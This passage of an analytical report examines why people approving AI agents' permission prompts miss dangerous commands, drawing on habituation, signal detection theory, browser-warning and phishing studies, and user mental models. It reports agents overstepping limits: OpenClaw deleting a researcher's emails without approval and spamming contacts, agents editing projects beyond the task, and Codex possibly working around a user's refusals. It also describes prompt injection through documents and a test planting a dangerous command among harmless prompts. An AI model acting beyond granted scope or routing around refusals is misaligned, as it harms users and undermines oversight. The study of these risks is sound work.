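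Habit mattered most. A participant's first-round choice accounted for about 35% of the variation in second-round choices. Adding the time each person took to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, so effort mattered too. Unlike agent users, these participants knew the exact odds. If first choices persist as much with agents, a developer who turns on bypass mode for one urgent job may leave it on without reconsidering. The tired practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* who clicked through familiar prompts may not have weighed the risk either.

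Herley's later work depends less on users being right. He argues that when nobody can force people to follow advice, their own judgement of its burden and benefit determines whether they follow it, even if they misjudge both. This fairly describes a user alone with her agent, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because every ignored warning then counts as proof that following it seemed too much trouble. The theory is more useful when it predicts differences, such as users taking more care when more is at stake. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives that prediction modest support, since developers were less likely to skip close review for passwords than for internet access.

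If people respond to risk but judge it badly, advice should go to those who would gain from it. Redmiles and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 online workers and arbitrarily chosen hacking risks. If everyone used two-factor authentication, the group would lose $126 a week, because the time it took would cost more than the theft it prevented. If only the workers who would benefit used it, the group would gain $96. An agent's maker could similarly save its strongest warnings for users who connect a production database.

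### When makers give advice instead of changing the product

A company that finds a risk in its product can redesign it, but that takes engineers and may remove features that customers like. Adding a paragraph to a help page costs the company almost nothing, leaves the work to users, and gives the company something to point to if things go wrong. Herley compares users' attention to a common pasture that villagers overgraze, since each new piece of advice uses a little more of it and the advice's author loses nothing. The author also gains nothing by withdrawing old advice.

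Herley's later example is password theft. Criminals who steal a website's file of scrambled passwords can guess as many times as they like, so websites demanded stronger passwords from every user. A website can defeat the same attack by storing the file more securely, which it has to do only once. Herley concludes that designers should ask users for effort only after running out of other solutions.

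*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents. Developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and the amount of work completed, and treat human oversight as separate from the system's quality. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. If developers don't measure her 31 hours a year, a design that wastes those hours can still score well.

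This doesn't prove that agent makers write safety advice to avoid better engineering. They can lose customers when agents destroy files, and some now do work they used to leave to users. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the extra computation its automatic reviewer uses. The company also benefits, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can work longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been more productive.

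Makers can reply that they can't take over all of this work, because only the user knows what she intended. The user who gave the command to delete old branches, for example, didn't say whether she meant the ones on the shared server. Whether to delete those depends on what she wanted, so a sandbox or general rule alone can't settle it.

Some actions need a prompt to confirm what the user intends, but far fewer than users are prompted about, because the request often makes the intention clear enough. For example, someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. An automatic reviewer blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

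When the request leaves real doubt, the agent can ask a specific question, such as whether to delete the shared branches too. Spending 30 seconds on one such question every working day would cost a user about $90 a year. But recognising when to ask is difficult. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), automated permission systems have missed some cases of overreach in tests with deliberately ambiguous requests.

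## Repeated prompts and rare dangers

A user who thinks prompts are worth her time to read can still approve a dangerous one. The usual explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a stimulus as it recurs without consequence. But she might also read every word and still approve. Dangerous requests are rare, so approving is nearly always right, and she needs strong evidence before it makes sense to refuse.

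The two causes need different remedies. Changing how the prompt looks could regain a habituated user's attention, but it can't help a user who has read the prompt and reasonably judged it harmless.

### How attention to a warning fades

Most of this research rests on the theory that the brain compares what a person sees with a stored memory and responds more weakly when the match is closer. People don't notice this happening, so asking them about it reveals little. Researchers at Brigham Young University measured brain activity and eye movements instead.

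In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) found the same result with eye tracking in *Your Memory is Working Against You*.

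These experiments presented many warnings in a short time. They couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight, or whether people who look less carefully also make worse decisions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments that tested both questions.

In one study, 15 people spent about half an hour in a scanner on five consecutive days while a camera followed their eyes. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same. The rest changed, appearing with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling or growing larger. Over the week, the average number of times people's eyes came to rest on a warning fell from 9.1 to 7.35. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more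 slowly for the warnings that changed.

The other experiment measured behaviour, since participants in the scanner had nothing to refuse. It followed 102 students who believed they were reviewing Android apps from a store unconnected with the researchers. On each of 15 weekdays, they had to install three apps on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on those four.

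At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while the 47 whose warning kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

This is the best evidence that repetition alone can make people less safe. About 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission, so danger wasn't rare, and the students knew which permissions to refuse. Some students in both groups may have grown bored or noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, so neither explains the difference between the groups. Both groups started at 87%, so the changing designs weren't simply more alarming. The changing designs prevented 21 of the 32 percentage points of decline, so roughly two-thirds of the decline seems to have come from seeing the same warning again.

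The students saw about 71 warnings each in three weeks. Some Claude Code users answer that many prompts in a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds that a student would refuse a risky app by about 2.7%. That figure may not carry over to agents. The students saw only about five warnings a day and had nights and weekends to recover, so the decline could be steeper when prompts come faster.

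For the same reason, a changing prompt may work less well for agents. Vance and colleagues used 16 designs and introduced four new ones every four days. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day could see all 16 in a morning. She would also see prompts jiggle for routine test runs, and might turn them off.

### Habits that spread from one box to another

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into animated and photographic ones. After each picture, workers had to click "continue" to dismiss a small box showing their score. At one point, a different box appeared, usually a security message that seemed to come from the website with the picture. Half the workers saw it after their first picture and the rest after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed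 14 score boxes.

One message, a request for the worker's location, closely resembled the score box. About 25% of workers accepted it after one picture and 46% after fifteen. A request to install a browser extension looked fairly similar to the score box, and acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that rise is weaker. The researchers found no significant change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside the file).

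To check whether the workers were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a yellow duck instead of a warning. They responded to the duck about as quickly after fifteen pictures as after one, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

The evidence that similarity matters is weaker than the evidence that habits spread. Only about 3% of workers accepted the message about saving a program, even at the start. If the odds of accepting it had risen as much as they did for the location request, only two or three more people out of 60 would have accepted it, too few for the experiment to detect. The messages also differed in what they asked for, and a request to save an unexpected program may have alarmed people regardless of how it looked.

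A much larger experiment suggests that people bring such habits with them from other software. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and layout of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or its buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary, and more likely when it resembled a software licence agreement, which most people click through to install a program. The researchers concluded that years of such agreements had taught people to accept without reading. They inferred this from the clicks and didn't measure attention, but a habit learned elsewhere would explain why the dialog's appearance affected consent.

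The habit of approving harmless agent prompts can easily carry over to dangerous ones, because a request to run the tests and a request to delete a database can appear in the same box with the same buttons. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous prompt differed from the others only in its text. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which might also be explained by a habit formed over months of clicking through similar boxes before the study. Anthropic doesn't report how much experience they had with agents.

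### When refusing is usually a mistake

Even if the shop owner isn't habituated and reads every prompt to the end, she still has to decide what to do when a command looks slightly odd. Signal detection theory describes how to make such decisions when the evidence is uncertain.

Take a command that sends a file to an unfamiliar address. If 20% of dangerous actions look like this and only 1% of harmless ones do, the evidence ratio is 20, meaning that the prompt is 20 times as likely to appear for a dangerous action as for a harmless one. That doesn't yet make the command dangerous, because harmless actions are so much more common. She should refuse when

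evidence ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)

where *b* is again the base rate of dangerous prompts. The formula says that she should refuse when the damage she can expect from approving is greater than the delay she can expect from refusing.

Suppose a wrong approval does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user should approve a prompt unless it is at least about 10 times as likely to appear for a dangerous action as for a harmless one. If 34% of prompts are dangerous, the user should refuse unless the prompt is more than about 50 times as likely to appear for a harmless action. The same odd-looking command could therefore deserve approval in one setting and refusal in the other.

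Higher stakes lower the threshold too. If a wrong approval could wipe out the shop's database and do 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, she should refuse at an evidence ratio as low as 0.1, even if only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. The rarity of dangerous prompts therefore makes approval sensible when the possible harm is small, but there is still a strong case for caution when it is large.

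Caution also feels like a mistake when danger is rare. Suppose a skilled reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses only 5% of harmless ones. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, she stops nine of them but also refuses about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of her refusals are right, and the rest hold up the agent for nothing. If 34% of the prompts were dangerous, about 90% of her refusals would be right.

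After refusing a few hundred harmless prompts, most people would start to approve prompts they had doubts about. The table shows how many dangerous prompts they would then miss. It assumes the standard textbook model, in which the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless prompts and another of equal width for dangerous ones. All three reviewers pay full attention and use the best threshold for a cost ratio of 1 to 100. They differ only in how well they distinguish the two kinds of prompt, measured by the share they would sort correctly if half were dangerous.

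| Sorted correctly in an even mix | Dangers caught at 1 in 1,000 | Harmless prompts refused at 1 in 1,000 | Dangers caught at 34% | Harmless prompts refused at 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 75% | 1.2% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 84% | 44% | 1.6% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 74% | 13% | 0.8% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The least skilled of these reviewers always pays full attention yet catches only 13% of rare dangers, almost exactly the rate of Anthropic's testers. A low catch rate alone therefore can't prove that the testers were inattentive, though they may have been. When danger is common, the same reviewer should refuse almost everything, which makes the agent useless.

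People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, tend to miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one. Experiments suggest that people also miss a larger share of phishing emails when such emails are rare.

### A game in which a third of commands were threats

A browser game comes closest to testing how people review AI agents' commands when threats are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on more than 40,000 runs in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them. By comparison, Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 13.6% of them caught it.

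The difference is large and in the direction signal detection theory predicts, but too much else differed for it to count as a test. The players knew they were looking for threats, while the testers had coding to do and didn't know what Anthropic was measuring. A run of the game averaged about ten decisions, too few for much habituation, whereas some testers had answered more than 50 prompts. The two groups also saw different commands. Players chose to take part, many probably after seeing the game on a forum for programmers, and may have known more about security than most users.

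The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Half the requests in it were unsafe, a higher share than in the game, yet volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught only 45% of the unsafe ones. Many of these were dangerous because of earlier steps that the prompt didn't show. This suggests that how much a prompt shows can matter more than how common the dangers are.

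The game's results support this. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of attempts to read files holding passwords and similar secrets. They did worst with "npm run analyze", which runs a script the project has saved as "analyze". In the game, this script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents, but 65% of players approved the command. Across three commands of this type, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code.

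A familiar name gives the user reason to think a command is harmless, and it usually is. The players who approved "npm run analyze" may have skipped the history out of habit, for lack of time, or because they had run similar scripts hundreds of times without trouble, but the game provides no way to tell which.

Players also mistakenly blocked safe commands. They blocked one that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and one that points a project to a company's internal software library 59% of the time. Some of their success against threats therefore came from blocking many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A typical run had only three or four threats, so some players must also have caught them all by luck.

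Wauters found that players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end of a run. He suggests fatigue and time pressure as possible explanations. The rise occurred within about ten commands, as time ran out, so it is weak evidence of how users would perform over a working day with an agent.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in everyday use and found that most kinds worked well. Laboratory studies in the 2000s had suggested that people routinely ignored browser warnings, as we would expect if repetition always wore out attention.

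Firefox users clicked through 7% of warnings about malware (harmful software) and 9% of those about phishing, while Chrome users clicked through 23% and 18%. Users of both browsers clicked through certificate warnings more often, at 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, while many certificate warnings were false alarms. People therefore heeded the more accurate warnings more often, as signal detection theory would predict.

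The difference in repetition is unlikely to explain why 23% of people clicked through malware warnings and 70% clicked through certificate errors. During the roughly five-week study, Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings showed 2.8 on average, and those that showed any certificate errors showed 3.7, a difference of only about one warning. However, the averages may hide a few users who saw the same error every day, and the two warnings had different text.

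False alarms don't explain everything either, because Firefox and Chrome users reacted so differently to the same kind of error. Akhawe and Felt suggest several reasons. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its figures left out the warnings people would have been most likely to heed.

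In Chrome, users clicked through the most common certificate error most often and fastest. About half the decisions to proceed past it took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the least common of the three main errors. The researchers call this consistent with warning fatigue. It is equally consistent with users having learned that the most common error is usually a false alarm, and so needing less time to dismiss it.

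The field data also suggest that laboratory studies can overstate click-through rates. In an earlier laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 80% of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning, more than twice the rate in everyday use. Of those participants, 46% said they did so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had the same two reasons to approve, so people working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6%.

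Other studies found that users weigh a warning against what they already believe. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) analysed 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new sites. In a survey, people explained that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They reasoned soundly but underestimated the danger. Attackers do break into reputable sites, and nearly all the warnings were correct.

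Beliefs could also shift quickly. In February 2013, a hacked advertising network set off malware warnings on popular sites such as YouTube. News outlets told people to heed the warnings, and the share of users who clicked through them fell from 15% to 8%. It returned to 15% once the warnings disappeared from those sites. Users could hardly have reacted to the news if they had stopped noticing the warnings.

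*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning, asking why they reacted as they did. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and neither habituation nor any other single failure dominated. The survey may undercount habituation, since people can't easily report a lapse of attention they didn't notice, but it shows that many users could give a reason for their reaction.

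These studies show that people don't ignore every warning they see more than once, but they are less reassuring about agents. A browser warning fills the screen, interrupts something unusual, and may appear only a few times a month. A permission prompt is routine, and nearly all prompts are for harmless actions. Agent prompts therefore combine the frequent repetition of the app-store experiment with even more false alarms than certificate errors produce.

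### Telling the two explanations apart

Habituation and rarity lead to different predictions about what would make agent users more careful.

| Change | If habituation is the cause | If rarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| More harmless prompts come before a dangerous one | Users catch less | Users catch less only if they conclude that danger is rare |
| Users return after a night's rest | They catch somewhat more | No change |
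| Prompts keep changing their appearance | Users catch more | No change |
| Users learn that attacks have become common | Little change | Users catch more |
| The prompt shows the code a script will run | It helps users who still look | Users catch more |

The fall in Anthropic's catch rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts fits both explanations. A tester might begin with a vague idea that one command in ten is dangerous, held about as firmly as if she had seen ten commands and one had been bad. After 50 harmless commands, her estimate would fall to one in 60. With a cost ratio of 1 to 100, her threshold for refusing would rise from 0.09 to 0.59, even if she read the last command as carefully as the first.

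The rate at which people refuse harmless commands would help show whether they have become worse at recognizing danger or only more reluctant to refuse. A skilled reviewer might catch 90% of dangers and wrongly refuse 5% of harmless prompts. If her catch rate drops to 75% and her wrong refusals drop to 1.2%, she can still tell the two apart as well as before but is more reluctant to refuse. If her catch rate drops to 75% while her wrong refusals stay at 5%, she has become worse at telling them apart because she is taking in less of what she sees, as habituation would predict. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can make this comparison from its study.

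A better experiment would vary repetition and rarity separately. Participants would do real coding work with an agent and answer 60 prompts, the last of which would be for the same dangerous command. For half the participants, 20 of the earlier prompts would also be dangerous, and they would learn this from a message after each one. The other half would see only harmless prompts before the last. Within each half, the prompts would look the same throughout for some people and change in appearance for the rest. If more people caught the final command when the prompts' appearance changed, that would point to habituation as a cause of misses. If more people caught it after seeing earlier dangers, that would point to rarity.

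A user who has learned that danger is rare may deliberately stop reading, which also reduces what she takes in. Paying some participants for each danger they catch would help distinguish this from lapses of attention, because payment should do more to help a user who had chosen not to read than one whose attention slips without her noticing. The experiment would also have to be large, because each person supplies only one final answer. Reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20% would take about 530 people per group, so comparing two groups would require about as many testers as Anthropic hired.

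Makers can remove harmless prompts before the result is known, since that should help under either explanation. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a filter removes 90% of the harmless ones without removing any dangerous ones. Users then see a tenth as many prompts, so they have less to habituate to, and about 1% of the prompts they see are dangerous. For the reviewer in the middle row of the earlier table, the best threshold falls from 10 to 1 and the catch rate rises from 44% to 84%. She would still refuse about 160 harmless prompts for every 10,000 prompts the agent generates. A real filter would mostly remove the prompts that are easiest to recognise as harmless and leave her the doubtful ones, so she would gain less than this.

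## What users believe agents do and where they see the threat

Even a user who reads every prompt has to judge it by what she believes agents do and who she thinks might want to harm her. Researchers call these beliefs a mental model. If her mental model is wrong, she can reason carefully and still reject good advice.

Wash interviewed home computer users for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010) and identified eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers. People used these models to choose security software and decide which expert advice to follow. Some thought hackers were criminals who target only rich or important people, a belief that gives them little reason to protect a family computer. Others thought viruses were faulty programs that do nothing until someone installs them, so avoiding suspicious downloads seemed like enough protection.

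A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that its operator uses to send spam or attack websites, and a family's computer is as useful for this as a millionaire's. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because many people, given their mental models of security, see no reason to guard against them.

This differs from Herley's explanation, in which people reject advice because following it takes more effort than it is worth. Someone who believes that no hacker wants her computer thinks the chance of harm is practically zero, so she will reject the advice even if following it takes only a second.

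Similar beliefs could mislead the shop owner about her agent. If she thinks attackers have to break into her accounts, she will choose a strong password but see no point in logging out before the agent browses the web. A prompt injection needs no password, because the agent is already logged in. If she thinks of the agent as a sensible employee, she will expect it to check with her before doing anything drastic, so narrow permissions will seem unnecessary.

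### Permissions that Android users misunderstood

Phone apps were an early test of what people understand about permissions. In 2011, Android listed what an app would be able to do, and users had to accept the whole list to install it. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in person. About 17% of people in each group paid attention to the list when installing an app. The researchers could assess attention for 24 of the 25 people they observed. Four looked at the list, ten knew it existed but didn't look, and ten were unaware of it.

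Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. By that standard, 21% of answers were correct, but 53% included at least one correct option. Many people had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but misjudged its scope.

The researchers also asked the 25 people whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly. Eleven wrongly believed it could, often because they assumed that another permission, such as internet access, allowed it. One of the eleven had some experience developing Android apps. To know what an app can't do, a user has to know which permissions exist and which of them are missing from the app's list.

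People also appeared more careful in the survey than in the interviews. In the survey, 57% said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. When interviewers asked for details, only five of the 25 interviewees could describe such a case, and two of them understood hardly any of the permissions they saw.

### What software practitioners say they understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, mostly about patterns from the interviews. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how agents behave and 24.3% said they partly did, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed.

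One interviewee said that he understood "only observable things", meaning the output, and several others knew what an agent had produced but not how it decided when to ask permission or where their data went. Another trusted his tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Almost half the interviewees said they had partial or no understanding, a much larger share than in the survey. The two shares aren't directly comparable because the survey asked different people and offered fixed answers, but talking through the details may have made the interviewees notice what they couldn't explain.

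The 107 respondents who went on to questions about permission requests could choose several answers.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check which file a request names | 31.8% |
| They look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

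In answer to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, although only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. They may mean that they pay attention when it seems to matter, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. All of these figures are self-reports from volunteers, and if people overstate their care with agents as they seem to have done with Android, the true share of careful readers is lower than 47.7%.

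The answers also suggest that practitioners see damage as the main threat. 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Read-only access is still risky, because a leak starts with reading a file, and hidden instructions reach an agent when it reads a web page or document. An agent with read-only access to the shop's files and permission to load web pages could pass a customer list to an attacker without changing any files.

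Practitioners do worry about secrets. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. Some of them may already have done so, since a developer who keeps a file of passwords in the project folder has given Claude Code access to that file without answering a permission prompt.

### Permissions, tasks and refusals

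The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, as with the game's "npm run analyze" command. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action expecting one result and got another. Some agents also hand parts of a job to other agents that work in parallel, and another interviewee said you "can't really perceive" what those agents are doing.

Users may also assume that an agent will use its access only for the task they requested. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's introductory notes. Neither agent necessarily broke a permission rule, because the software enforced only the permissions, which allowed changes beyond the requested task.

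The same gap can affect people who aren't using the agent. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used the open-source agent OpenClaw to prepare a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. A user who connects a messaging app may be thinking of one conversation, but the connection can let the agent message everyone in the address book.

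Refusing a request can be just as misleading. An interviewee who was debugging a program with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. He believed it had found a way around his refusals. The researchers point out that it may have found an alternative he would have allowed, since agents normally try another approach when one is blocked. He had no way to tell which it had done. A user who refuses to let an agent read her password file may mean only that file, or may want the agent to give up on anything that requires her password, but the button records the same answer in both cases.

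### An instruction that disappeared

Agents usually follow instructions written in plain language, so users can easily mistake an instruction for an enforced limit. In February 2026, Summer Yue lost a large number of emails by making this mistake. She directs alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab.

OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she then told it to review her real inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. It began moving hundreds of emails to the trash and the archive without showing her a plan. In a post quoted in Ahmed's (2026) *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, she said she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had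 to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

Yue's explanation was that her instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes how, when a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text so that the agent can continue. This process, called compaction, can lose details, and her real inbox was large enough to trigger it. The agent had followed her instruction for weeks on the small inbox, but that hadn't tested what it would do once the instruction was gone.

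Another user suggested that the cause was OpenClaw's own settings, which included instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, though she might have missed some. The exact cause remains uncertain, but under either explanation, her instruction worked only as long as the model had it and gave it priority over other text. If she had connected the mailbox with permission to read but not to delete, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, whether or not the model followed her instruction.

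Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she was experienced and had taken two precautions that sound sensible, a trial run and an order to wait. Both depended on the belief that an agent will keep following an instruction once it has accepted it.

### Threats that arrive in a document

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About half said they either kept sensitive information out of the chatbot or always edited it before entering it. This focus on what users give away fits prompt injection poorly, because the risk from an attack through outside content depends on where that content came from and what the chatbot can reach.

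Among the 601 who used chatbots at work, 39% had entered text, documents or images that they hadn't created, and 24% had connected the chatbot to another program, such as a calendar or email. The 12% who had done both were the most exposed, because an instruction hidden in someone else's document could then reach the connected program. Among the 763 who used chatbots in their leisure time, 8% had done both.

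The survey took place in mid-2024, before agents were common, and most of the uploaded files were presumably harmless. Its questions covered what people did but not whether they had heard of prompt injection, so some may have known the risk and accepted it. But people who rated themselves as good with technology or chatbots were no less likely to share outside content or connect programs. The only factor that predicted connecting a program at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots.

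More than half of respondents didn't know whether their conversations could help train a model, and 76.5% weren't sure whether they could opt out. Attacks on agents are harder to understand than these data practices, so few respondents probably had a clear idea of how an attacker could use a sentence in a PDF to take control of their calendar.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An agent can also go wrong on a website that contains no hidden instructions. Dark patterns are designs that steer visitors into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent, which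 they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

Participants avoided more traps when supervising. The avoidance rate rose for ten of the 16 designs, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The researchers' text gives 14 improvements, but their table shows ten. The rate rose from 33% to 80% for boxes ticked in advance, and fell from 40% to 25% on a site that made registration look compulsory when it wasn't. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person's choice could move a rate by nine percentage points.

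Yet participants noticed less manipulation when they supervised the agent, reporting none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Supervisors often skipped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a trap they hadn't seen. Operator had also performed best of six agents in an earlier test on the same sites, so part of their success was due to the agent. The same supervisors might do much worse with an agent that made poorer choices.

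The recordings showed what Operator did but rarely why, and 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess its reasons. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Another said of the products it hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Users can add a guess like this to their mental model without testing it, because someone who believes her agent always looks for the lowest price has no reason to check whether it did.

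### Confidence after missing a fault

Programmers can test an agent's code by running it, which should help them correct a false belief about it, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) left most of the hidden faults unfixed. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 such faults for which there was a usable result, although the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

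Participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a fault and gave a rating. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the task required, but it was often the wrong kind.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the silent faults, participants ran a test or asked a question that could expose the fault in 35 cases. In five of those, they had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

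These were small exercises with little at stake. The faults varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 75% of them in the charges task but only 8% in the hardest task. The experiment also involved faulty code rather than dangerous actions. Still, it suggests that asking users whether they feel sure about an approval is a poor way to find out whether they understand it.

### Does better understanding change behaviour?

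Some evidence suggests that users' beliefs and skills are linked to whether they protect themselves and fix faults. Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users and found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say they protected themselves. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language used fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

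After the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, the share of silent faults they fixed also rose, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it addressed what the task required, and they more often recognised a fault when they saw the evidence. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Suspicion may also have contributed, since one participant said the results made him think there "might be a trap in the questions".

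Users' suspicion after a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the previous section's account of how users learn from harmless prompts to expect more of the same.

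Other results suggest that users who know more aren't always more careful. Frequent users of agents in the same experiment were no better at fixing silent faults than occasional users. Self-rated skill made no difference to what the British chatbot users uploaded or connected, and Yue lost emails despite her expertise. People can also be careful without understanding, like the two Android users who turned down apps because of permissions they couldn't explain. Wash and Rader conclude that more security education isn't always better and that different users need different messages.

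The conflicting results make more sense if what matters is knowing specifically what can go wrong. Programmers who know that a refund should reduce the total can think of a test for it, but years of using agents won't help them think of it. Users also have to act on what they know. Even if Yue had known that the agent could lose her instruction in a long session, she would still have had to remove its permission to delete.

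## Nudges and training

Nudges and training are meant to get users to take precautions, such as removing a permission, while leaving every decision to them. A nudge is a message or a way of presenting a choice that steers users without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive. Training teaches users something they can apply later.

### Telling phone users what their apps collected

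*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2014 study that followed 23 Android users for 22 days on their own phones. For the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. In the second week, they gave participants a permission manager, which could stop an app from reading the phone's location or contacts, and told them about it by email and text message. For the last eight days, they also sent one full-screen message a day. Each message showed how many times apps had accessed one type of data, named three of the apps and had a button that opened the permission manager.

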